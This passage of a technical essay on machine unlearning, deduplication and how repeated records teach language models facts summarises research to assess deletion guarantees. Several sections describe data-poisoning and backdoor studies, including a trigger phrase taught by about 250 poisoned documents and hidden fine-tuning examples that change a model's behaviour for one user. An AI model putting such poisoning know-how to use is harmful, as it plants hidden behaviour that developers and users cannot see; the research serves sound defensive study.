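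After a target was deleted, the models nearly always answered its paraphrased questions better than they had before fine-tuning. They also generally retained the target itself better when its paraphrases were in the training data. But when the team trained models on the targets alone and then deleted them, the models could still answer paraphrased questions they had never been trained on. The methods had evidently suppressed one wording of the question without removing the answer, so the remaining paraphrases account for only part of the failure.

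### How much of the bad data a developer must find

The clearest measurements of partial deletion come from work on corrupted training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) consider cases where developers discover that someone has tampered with their data but can identify only some of the affected records. In one test, the team added a small white mark to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave them all the same wrong label. A model trained on these data has a *backdoor*, meaning that it assigns that label to any picture with the mark.

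The team then deleted between 10% and 100% of the marked images and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they deleted less than 80%, and even deleting 80%, which left only 100 marked images (0.2% of the original dataset), did not remove the backdoor. Other deletion methods that rely on the retained data also did poorly, because the model kept learning the backdoor from those data.

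Partial deletion worked better in another test, where the team swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The more of the mislabelled images they deleted, the better the retrained model became at telling the two apart. This makes sense because the correct labels contradict the wrong ones. Nothing in the dataset contradicted the rule about the white mark, so a few examples were enough to teach it. A fact such as the bell's weight is presumably more like the backdoor, since no other document in the corpus gives a different weight.

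Later work has adopted this setting. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that ordinary retraining is no longer the gold standard when corrupted records may remain, and that the task becomes harder when a smaller share of those records is identified. Triantafillou and colleagues classify the task as unlearning rather than untraining. They report that Schoepf and colleagues (2025) have begun to study how a corruption's regularity affects whether a deletion method can generalise from the identified examples to the rest.

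### Removing more than the forget set

One method, *Selective Synaptic Dampening*, did remove the backdoor when only 10% of the marked images had been identified. It shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the other data. Goel and colleagues found a few weights with an extremely strong link to the backdoor, so shrinking them disabled it even for marked images that nobody had identified. The method also reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points, from 90.5%. It failed completely on the cats and dogs, where no small set of weights stood out.

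The experiment was also easier than a real search in one respect, because the identified images were a random sample of all the marked ones. A text search mostly finds documents that resemble each other. A method that generalises from 25 versions of one newspaper article might remove the article's wording but leave what the model learned from the ledger.

Xu and colleagues extended the forget set instead. They generated new paraphrases of each question and answer to be deleted, then trained the models to forget the original and its paraphrases together, while adding a little noise to the models' internal representations. The models' answers to the related questions then overlapped with the original answers about as little as they had before fine-tuning, and their general language ability hardly changed. The developer doesn't have to find the paraphrases in the corpus, but the new ones must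 be similar enough to them.

Neither approach comes with a certificate. The standard certificate doesn't suit them because they are meant to make the model forget something that the retrained reference model would still know.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) identifies a related problem for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Two different datasets can produce the same model but require very different results after the same deletion. In one example, a model stores only the smallest number with a positive label. The datasets {3, 5} and {3, 90} both give 3, but after 3 is deleted, the right answers are 5 and 90. A method that receives only the model and the deleted number cannot determine which to return. Radić and colleagues prove that for some standard learning algorithms, no useful method of this kind can guarantee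 any fixed ε for all datasets. To make such deletions possible, the model would have to store extra information about its training data.

The same ambiguity arises with the bell. On the illustrative curve, a model trained on only the 25 copies and reposts states the weight in 99.3% of runs, and a model trained on all 40 documents does so in 99.97%. The two are almost impossible to tell apart by asking about the bell. But after the 25 are deleted, the first reference model never states the weight, while the second states it in 95% of runs. A method that is given only the model and the 25 documents cannot reliably match both. This is a serious problem for a certificate, but a developer who wants to remove a hazardous fact would in either case prefer a model that never states it.

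### Was the request simply incomplete?

A defender of the standard definition can reply that it works as intended. The developer asked to have 25 documents removed, the procedure removed their influence, and the certificate confirms this. If the model can still output the bell's weight, the request missed some copies, and the remedy is to search for them more thoroughly.

This reply is convincing for personal data, because McSherry's distinction between data from a person and data about a person applies here too. If the definition required removing everything related to someone's messages, deletion could erase what others had contributed and wanted to keep. Triantafillou and colleagues don't propose abandoning untraining either. They consider both goals important and want researchers to state which one they mean.

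For hazardous content, the reply is correct but doesn't settle the main question, which is whether the model retains the fact. That depends on how many of the copies the search found, which the certificate doesn't measure. A certificate for the same 25 documents could have exactly the same ε and δ whether the group had 25 members or 40.

Stating the guarantee in terms of S^full would fix this in principle, but someone would still have to determine what S^full contains, and a partial forget set isn't enough to determine that. The 25 copies and reposts could be a sample of documents about the bell's weight, documents about Vellin, or articles from one newspaper. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unlearning is conceptual and that developers may be unable to specify S^full in practice. A general ability, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set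 of records. A single fact is easier, because a reader can usually tell whether a document states it.

Developers could also use the documents they have found to search for the rest. Goel and colleagues consider this approach for corrupted data and expect it to work when the corruption is easy to detect and many examples have been identified. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the corruption is subtle and few examples have been identified.

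Most of the benefit of a better search also comes from finding the last few documents. On the illustrative curve, finding and deleting the first 25 of the 40 documents lowers the rate at which a retrained model outputs the weight by 5 percentage points. The next 11 lower it by 40 points, and the last four by 55.

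## How repetition turns into knowledge

A model trained on a repeated text may learn to reproduce its wording, to answer questions about its facts, or both. Someone who wants to know what the Vellin bell weighs only needs the model to answer the question, and a model that can recite the newspaper article may still fail to do that. The number of records affects the two abilities differently.

### Repeated passages

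Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 100-character string appeared in the training data of several language models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They then let the models generate text freely and counted how often each string appeared in the output. On average, the models generated a string that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If a model generated strings in proportion to their frequency in its training data, the factor would be ten.

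This steep rise is consistent with the flat curve for large groups in the bell example. A model that writes freely seldom produces any particular string, so the rate starts near zero and has plenty of room to grow. The probability of a correct answer to a direct question can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off.

Text that is repeated on the web may also be unusually easy to learn, as licence notices and advertisements probably are. To rule this out, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) chose texts at random and inserted them into the training data a set number of times. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Book passages, artificial biographies and test questions appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

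The number of copies needed depended on the test. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the text measurably better than passages it had never seen. It got better at continuing a passage word for word only with 16 or more copies. On some sets of test questions, a single copy raised accuracy. The larger model needed fewer copies than the smaller one.

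However, a few copies can have very little effect. In the training run by Bordt and Pawelczyk, repeating test questions four times raised the model's accuracy on them by about 1 percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

### Near-copies

Records that share only part of their wording also add to each other's effect. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 books. Each book contained ten versions of an artificial 100-token sequence: the original and nine copies with some tokens replaced. The researchers then used a membership inference attack to distinguish the originals from similar sequences that were not in the data. They measured the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sequence from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

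With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. Replacing 4 tokens in each version lowered it only to 0.87. Replacing 32 tokens, about a third of the sequence, lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy of the original.

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the latest version of this work, converts such scores into an exchange rate, which is the effect of one near-copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. To calculate it, the team found how many exact copies would make the original as easy to detect as the modified versions did, and divided by the number of modified versions. The first two rows of the table cover several models, and the others cover a single model with 1.3 billion parameters.

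| How the near-copy differs from the original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Chunks shuffled, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

These measured values correspond to the dependence coefficients that had to be invented for the bell. If each of the ten edited reposts counts as 0.65 of a copy and each of the ten paraphrases as 0.13 to 0.34, the article and its descendants count as about 23 to 25 exact copies. The five independent reports share hardly any wording with the article and would add almost nothing. The invented coefficients gave a total of 28.

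The rates measure how well a model remembers the article's wording. When the team replaced a tenth of the tokens with words that fitted the context, a near-copy counted as 0.65 of an exact copy. With random words it still counted as 0.54, so preserving the meaning added little. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token runs with the original also counted the most. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens. They add that the balance might differ in larger models trained from scratch, because theirs were fairly small and had only continued an earlier training run.

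Near-copies can greatly outnumber exact ones. The team searched SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, for near-copies of 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each sequence had about 3,000 further near-copies within 10 token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. If each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, the closest 3,000 are equivalent to 1,800 exact copies, which exceeds the 1,000 actual ones. The team extrapolated these counts from a scan of 5% of the data. A typical sentence will have far fewer near-copies, because the team deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences, but more than 700,000 sequences in the dataset occur at least 1,000 times.

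### Repeated facts

Counting the records for a fact requires a method that doesn't depend on wording. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used pairs of names. For the question of where Dante was born, their "relevant documents" were all the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. Questions about obscure things don't seem to be harder in themselves, because on a second set of questions, human accuracy was highest where there were few relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern for models.

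The team also tested the link by retraining. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had had few, because the original model had already done badly on them. Deleting whole groups therefore does remove knowledge, but in this experiment it also removed about 30% of the dataset.

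Much of that text was probably irrelevant. When the team read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the bell. If a third of relevant documents state the answer, the 40 that state the weight imply about 120 relevant documents. A straight line between BLOOM's two results, with document counts on a logarithmic scale, gives an accuracy of about 36% at that count. Deleting 36 of the 40 documents lowers this to about 26%. On the illustrative curve used earlier, the same deletion lowered the rate from 99.97% to 55%. BLOOM's curve is lower and much flatter, so a model is less likely to learn the fact from 40 documents, but deleting nine tenths of them also reduces accuracy by less.

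This estimate compares different facts with different counts, which isn't the same as deleting records about one fact. Trivia answers such as the names of large cities are also easier to guess than a weight in kilograms, which raises accuracy for facts with low counts. BLOOM also dates from 2022.

More recent work on open training data supports the general pattern. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person, place or other entity in the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on the result. The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention only one of them or the popularity of their Wikipedia pages. OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on far more text, correctly answered 13.9% of the questions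 in one test, but 74% of questions whose subject and answer often appear together.

*Frequency*, however, has to mean how often the fact appears, not how often the names in it appear. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much worse a 7-billion-parameter model then answered questions about them. The loss had a correlation of −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, with how common the original names were in the training data. If familiar names helped, the loss should have been larger for common names. The number of documents that mention Vellin would similarly be a poor guide to whether a model can state the bell's weight.

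*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through its training and found that the probability of recalling a fact rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relationship appeared early, and the model could already recall many common facts at its first checkpoints, long before it had been trained on most of the documents that state them.

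The size of the model matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked every reference against public catalogues. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α × log₁₀P + β × log₁₀S + γ)

Here quality is a score between 0 and 1 for the accuracy of the references, P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The formula explains 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single model family.

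Their suggested explanation is that a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with each other. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. Along the steep part of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08. Within the Llama family, a tenfold larger model raised it by about 0.22, roughly the gain from 600 times as many works. A group of records too small to teach today's model a fact may therefore be large enough to teach a bigger model. S is only a rough measure of repetition, though, because further papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

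### Why varied wording can teach a fact better

In exact copies, the same words always come before the fact. A model can learn to produce "412 kilograms" after one sentence from the newspaper article without connecting the weight to the bell. If 40 documents word the fact differently, the only cues they share are references to the bell and to its weight, so the model has to rely on those cues, which also appear when a user asks how much the bell weighs.

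*Hubble* illustrates both points with artificial biographies that list facts such as a person's birthplace, university and occupation. When Wei and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model the rest of a biography and asked it to choose the missing detail from several candidates, its accuracy was close to 100% after only 16 exact copies. When they gave it only the person's name, its accuracy was much lower. They then trained another model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high repetition counts, this model was more accurate than the first when given only the name.

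A paraphrase can thus count as a third of a copy or less for memorizing the article's wording, but as more than a full copy for answering questions about the bell. No single effective group size fits both. A developer who used the wording-based rates to estimate how reliably a model can state the bell's weight would underestimate the effect of the travel guides and forum answers, which a search for similar text is also most likely to miss.

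Varied wording doesn't always help. *Hubble*'s paraphrase-trained models were also trained on reworded questions from a general-knowledge test, but could not answer the originals. The team suspects that a handful of questions is too few for a model to generalize beyond them.

A model can need a great many paraphrases to learn a fact. Bordt and Pawelczyk had a language model paraphrase each of four texts about fictitious things 10,000 times. During training, software regularly tested how well their model knew the facts and added more paraphrases whenever the model fell behind a target. In total, the paraphrases made up 26 million of the 210 billion training tokens, and the trained model answered 25% of the questions about the facts correctly. If a paraphrase is about 500 tokens long, paraphrases of each text were inserted about 13,000 times on average.

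This number isn't a minimum, because the software aimed for slow, steady progress throughout training. Bordt and Pawelczyk also note that the small model they used to paraphrase may have produced less informative text than people would. Still, the number is far higher than 16 copies of a biography, which shows how much the necessary group size depends on the model, the test and the schedule.

### Does the count matter, or the share?

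*Hubble* inserted the same texts the same number of times into training datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorisation rose more slowly in the larger dataset as the number of copies increased. The paper concludes that memorisation depends on a text's share of the training data, and recommends diluting sensitive text with more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They added training documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase, to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever it sees the phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 documents created the backdoor and 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035%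 of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Part of the disagreement comes from model size. In this comparison, the models grew along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, which could cancel out the dilution. *Hubble* kept model size fixed. But Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well.

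The two teams' different measurements may explain the remaining difference. Souly and colleagues count a backdoor as successful if the trigger raises the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of every run, so the effect could have weakened considerably and still counted as a success. *Hubble* tracks gradual changes from a single copy upwards, where dilution is easier to see. A backdoor is also simple to learn, and nothing else in the data contradicts it.

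The two results therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Dilution can erase the effect of a small group, but it probably matters much less once the group is well above the number needed. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) supports this with a fine-tuning experiment in which hidden examples taught a model to answer someone called Michael in German. With 500 such examples, adding clean data weakened this behavior. With 1,500, the highest rate of German answers in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples.

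Some models fail to learn a fact even after seeing it thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of artificial biographies and web text. When 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters also learned almost none of a larger set after seeing each biography about 200 times. But accuracy rose quickly once the biographies' share of the data passed a threshold.

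Gu and colleagues compare a small model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and training fills it with whatever reduces errors most. A biography that makes up too small a share of the text doesn't reduce errors enough to be stored, however long training continues. The smaller model reached the threshold when biographies made up about 30% of the data, or roughly one millionth each. The larger model learned most of its 1.28 million biographies when they made up 40% of the data, about a third as much per biography. Larger models can evidently store rarer facts, so this limit offers little protection in the models that developers worry about most.

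Dilution is also harder for a fact already on the web. *Hubble* kept the number of copies fixed while adding other text, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will usually collect more copies of the fact too. Kandpal and Deng's team counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five corpora and found that the questions ranked very similarly in all of them, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding text from a different source therefore doesn't make a common fact rare.

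The effect of repeated records also depends on when they appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Two groups with the same number of records and the same share of the data can therefore affect the finished model very differently.

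### How often do hazardous facts recur?

None of these studies counts the records that contain any hazardous fact. Their counts for ordinary facts are only a substitute, and each count has its own bias.

The trivia questions give the most direct figures. The facts they cover typically have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, a large public corpus. If a third of those documents state the answer, each group contains roughly 30 to 30,000 documents. Even the smallest group has well over the 13 records at which the standard group bound becomes vacuous for a model with VaultGemma's privacy settings. But people write trivia questions about things that many readers might know. A specialised technical fact could appear in far fewer records, although one found in textbooks and lecture notes might appear in just as many.

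Some of the topics that Smith and colleagues used have millions of scholarly works, and others have fewer than 50. These figures count works on a topic, however, and a paper can discuss a topic at length without stating a given fact about it.

When a filter removes hazardous documents before training, the share of documents it flags can show how much text a developer would lose, but not how many documents contain each hazardous fact. If a filter flags one million documents, they could contain 100 hazardous facts with 10,000 documents each, or 100,000 facts with 10 each. The bound would be useless for groups of 10,000 documents, but might still exclude some outcomes for groups of 10. Some flagged documents will also be harmless, and others will contain several hazardous facts.

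A developer could try to count the groups directly. Kandpal and Deng's team processed 2.1 terabytes of text in about three weeks on a single machine with 128 processor cores, but only a third of the documents they sampled contained the answer. Gottesman and colleagues annotated 3.6 billion tokens more carefully, which took eight high-end GPUs five days. At the same rate, a corpus of 13 trillion tokens, about the size of VaultGemma's, would need about 29,000 GPUs for five days.

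Both methods also look for pairs of named things, such as Dante and Florence. The bell has a name, but 412 kilograms is a quantity, and a hazardous fact may be a quantity or a step in a procedure. To count how often such a fact appears, the software would have to recognise the same statement in any wording, which is much harder than matching names.

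## What deduplication removes and what it leaves

Most developers of large language models already remove much of the repeated text from their data before training. This *deduplication* saves computation and often gives a better model. It also shrinks the groups of records that state the same fact. If it cut every group to one or two records, a per-record guarantee would nearly be enough. But the standard methods detect repeated wording, so they leave most paraphrases and independent reports in the data, and many developers later add copies back on purpose.

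### Exact copies

The simplest method computes a *hash* of each document, a short code that is always the same for the same text and almost certainly different for any other. When several documents have the same hash, the software keeps one. It reads each document once and then compares only the hashes, so the method takes little computation even for billions of web pages.

Deduplication can remove most of a web corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. After discarding spam and other unsuitable pages, the developers had 38.7 billion English web documents. Removing exact duplicates by hashing cut these to 12.8 billion, a reduction of 67%. Some of the copies came from repeated crawls of the same websites.

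For the Vellin bell, exact hashing reduces the 15 identical articles to one. It misses everything else, because a single changed character gives a different hash. Even some of the 15 might remain if the sites put different dates or menus around the article and the software doesn't strip them.

### Repeated passages

Deduplication that compares whole documents leaves many repeated passages inside them. Kandpal and colleagues examined two web datasets whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. Both still contained millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten or more times, and some occurred tens of thousands of times.

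To find such passages, software can build a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other. Because the list has an entry for every position instead of one for every document, this takes far more memory than hashing. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) therefore removed near-duplicate documents first, using a more scalable method, to leave less text for this step. Olmo 3's developers did the same and also split the corpus into 57 parts. They removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) but kept at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents.

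Removing repeated passages greatly reduces verbatim memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on an ordinary web dataset and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Across a million samples from each, the second model reproduced about 20 times less of its training text. Two of the three membership inference methods tested also worked considerably less well on it. Deduplication therefore helps protect content such as a private letter or a licence key, where the exact text is sensitive.

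Deduplication is less effective at removing a fact. The software will remove the paragraph about the bell from a repost of the Vellin article if the paragraph is intact, but if the reposter has rewritten it, the bell's weight stays. A one-sentence quotation in a forum post also stays, because it is much shorter than 500 bytes.

### Near-copies

To catch edited copies, developers measure how much wording two documents share. The usual measure is *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of short word sequences that appear in both documents divided by the number that appear in at least one.

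Suppose the sequences are three words long. "The harbour bell in Vellin weighs 412 kilograms" contains six of them. Inserting "old" before "harbour" gives a sentence with seven, five of which also appear in the first sentence. Together the two sentences contain eight different sequences, so their similarity is 5/8, or 0.63. "Vellin's bell comes to 412 kilograms" gives the same weight but shares no sequences with either sentence, so its similarity to both is 0.

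One inserted word lowers the similarity score much less in a long document than in a short one. Developers often treat two documents as near-duplicates when their similarity is at least 0.8, the threshold used in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023). Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues aimed for 0.75 in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

Calculating the similarity of every pair of documents is impossible at web scale. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) needed five days to compare every pair in a set of 3 million documents. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so comparing Olmo 3's 12.8 billion documents at the same speed would take about 250,000 years.

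*MinHash* avoids this by estimating the similarity from short signatures. The software applies a hash function to every word sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. Every sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to give the smallest value, and the values kept for the two documents match only if that sequence appears in both. The probability of a match therefore equals the documents' Jaccard similarity, s.

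Penedo and colleagues used 112 different hash functions and divided the 112 results into 14 sets of eight. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all eight results match in at least one set, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The software only has to look for documents with a matching set, so it avoids nearly all the comparisons. In the test by Bore and colleagues, a MinHash system took two hours instead of five days and found 92% of the near-duplicates.

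The table applies the formula to a repost that keeps part of an article and replaces the rest with the same amount of new text.

| Share of the article kept | Jaccard similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 43% |
| 67% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.2% |

MinHash still detects a repost with a new headline or a few added advertisements, but it nearly always misses one in which a third of the text has been replaced. Paraphrases and independent reports have similarities close to zero. Bore and colleagues note that finding texts with the same meaning is a different problem.

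Memory also limits deduplication. *SlimPajama-DC* reports that comparing a whole corpus at once took 64 processor cores and up to 1.4 terabytes of memory. Many developers split the corpus into parts and deduplicate each one separately, so near-copies in different parts are never compared. Olmo 3's developers used 32 parts for MinHash, which still reduced 12.8 billion documents to 9.8 billion. But if a developer assigned documents to 32 parts at random, the Vellin article and its ten reposts would be spread across about nine parts, and one copy would survive in each. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that, for a dataset of 2 billion documents that had gone through MinHash in 16 parts, another pass over the whole dataset would have removed 45% of the documents.

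### Similar meaning

Only the last of the common methods compares texts by meaning. It uses an *embedding model*, a neural network that converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then treat each list as a direction in space and compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their directions. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical.

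Embedding a full web corpus takes a lot of computing, but a large developer has the resources to do it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded about 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight high-end GPUs. Olmo 3's web corpus has about 140 times as much text after deduplication, so embedding it in two days at the same speed per GPU would take about 1,100 GPUs.

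Deciding what to delete is harder. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that matched the content of programming problems. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were real matches. Deleting everything above that threshold would remove many texts that are only similar, such as articles about two different harbour bells, and would still miss the matches below it. The researchers had a language model read the candidate pairs to identify the real matches, but doing this for a whole corpus would take far more computation.

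An embedding also summarises a whole passage, so a travel guide that mentions the bell's weight in one sentence will have an embedding that reflects hotels and ferry times. The embedding of the foundry's ledger will resemble those of other ledgers.

Documents with similar meanings are common even in deduplicated data. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) embedded 192 million educational web documents that had already been deduplicated. They drew samples of different sizes and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. The similarity rose along a predictable curve in samples of up to about a million documents, but much faster in samples of more than 10 million. Small samples therefore understate how many documents in a full corpus nearly repeat each other.

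Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether such documents affect training in the same way. They translated 1,000 texts into Chinese, French and German and compared the gradients of each original and its translation. In stronger models, a translation's gradient was consistently closer to the original's than an unrelated English text's was, but in weaker models it was often no closer. So as models improve, the gradients of restatements that deduplication misses seem to become more nearly parallel, as those of exact copies are, which is the worst case for the group bound. This fits Shilov and colleagues' caution that their results on shared wording might not hold for larger models.

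### How much the filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the best measurements of what remains after deduplication. They searched Olmo 3's training data for *semantic duplicates* of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and CodeForces (competition problems). A training example counted if it posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the idea needed to solve the problem. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another programmer's function that did this with different names and a different method.

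They embedded all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the earlier data. For each problem, they took the closest matches in each dataset and had a language model judge up to 100 of them. Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate.

The team then tested published filters that developers use to remove benchmark problems from training data. Like most deduplication methods, these filters mainly detect shared wording.

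| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared 50-character string (used for GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared sequence of 13 words or tokens (used for GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash at 0.8, plus a 13-gram check | 0.1% | 0% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The percentages may make the filters look slightly less effective than they are. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so Spiesberger and colleagues were partly testing the filters on pairs that an earlier filter had left in. But those pairs are the right ones to examine for anyone who wants to know what remains in a deduplicated corpus.

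The counts of affected problems are lower bounds because the search covered only a small part of the early training data and stopped at 100 candidates per problem and dataset. In a check against human labels, the language model also missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was part of the other, and 17% of such MBPP pairs.

However, a benchmark problem is only a stand-in for a fact. Thousands of programmers have had to flatten a nested list, whereas few people have weighed the Vellin bell. A match is also defined more broadly than it would be for a fact, because a document either gives the bell's weight or doesn't. The share of problems with duplicates therefore can't be applied to hazardous facts, but filters can miss both for the same reason, which is that independent authors write the same content in their own words, as the foundry and the crane operator did.

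The duplicates also affect what a model can do. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They added duplicates to fine-tuning data at the same rate for a different test, which uses short stories that require several steps of reasoning. After ten passes over data containing reworded versions of the test problems, three models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the original problems than models fine-tuned without the reworded versions. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, a million training examples would contain about 400 duplicates of one problem, far more than the 13 records at which the standard group bound becomes vacuous in the VaultGemma example.

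Developers know about this gap. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's report on six open language models, describes a scan of all their training data for benchmark problems. The software looks for shared sequences of eight tokens and extends each match as far as it can. The team warns that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated problems. They removed about 89,000 documents, and most of the matches were nearly exact. In the worst-affected dataset, only 0.026% of documents matched, but that figure does not measure how many others contained restated problems.

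### Copies that developers keep

Removing more duplicates doesn't always give a better model. FineWeb is built from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl took over about ten years. Penedo and colleagues first ran MinHash deduplication across all the snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on those tokens were hardly better than models trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated.

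To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013, of which global deduplication had kept only about 10%. They trained one model on the text it kept and another on the text it removed, after deduplicating the removed text by itself. The model trained on the removed text was better. Much of the kept text consisted of advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the software had removed them from this one as duplicates.

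The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters smaller than about 100 can do harm. Those small clusters matter a great deal for a deletion guarantee, because a page that stayed online throughout could appear in FineWeb 96 times. Keeping only one document per web address removed 72% of the remaining tokens but made the models worse, so the team left the repeats in.

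Their tests probably understate the effect of repetition in a full-sized training run. They trained on samples of 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the dataset, so a document with 96 copies would appear fewer than twice on average, while training on the whole dataset would include all 96.

### Copies that developers add

Olmo 3's developers treat the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they prefer to remove as many copies as they can and then choose what to repeat. They score each document's quality within its topic, and in their example they discard the worst 40% of documents and use the best 5% seven times. They also greatly increased the share of text about science, mathematics and technology because this improved test results. Both choices could make a clear technical explanation of a hazardous fact appear more often in the training data.

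*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, records how many documents each cluster contained before deduplication so that developers can decide what to repeat. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web text, calls this *rehydration*. Documents from larger clusters get proportionally higher weights, up to a cap that keeps spam from dominating. Deduplication still removes all but one version of the Vellin article, but the remaining version can count as many copies in training.

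Developers can also train on the same data in several passes, called *epochs*. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs made a model about three times as likely to reproduce a training sequence, whether the sequence had few copies or many. Differential privacy accounts for epochs correctly, because ε covers the whole training run, however often it uses a record. But if a pipeline writes copies of a document into the dataset before private training starts, each copy counts as a separate record, as with VaultGemma. The model may learn the same amount from the document either way, but the document's guarantee is much weaker when its copies count as separate records.

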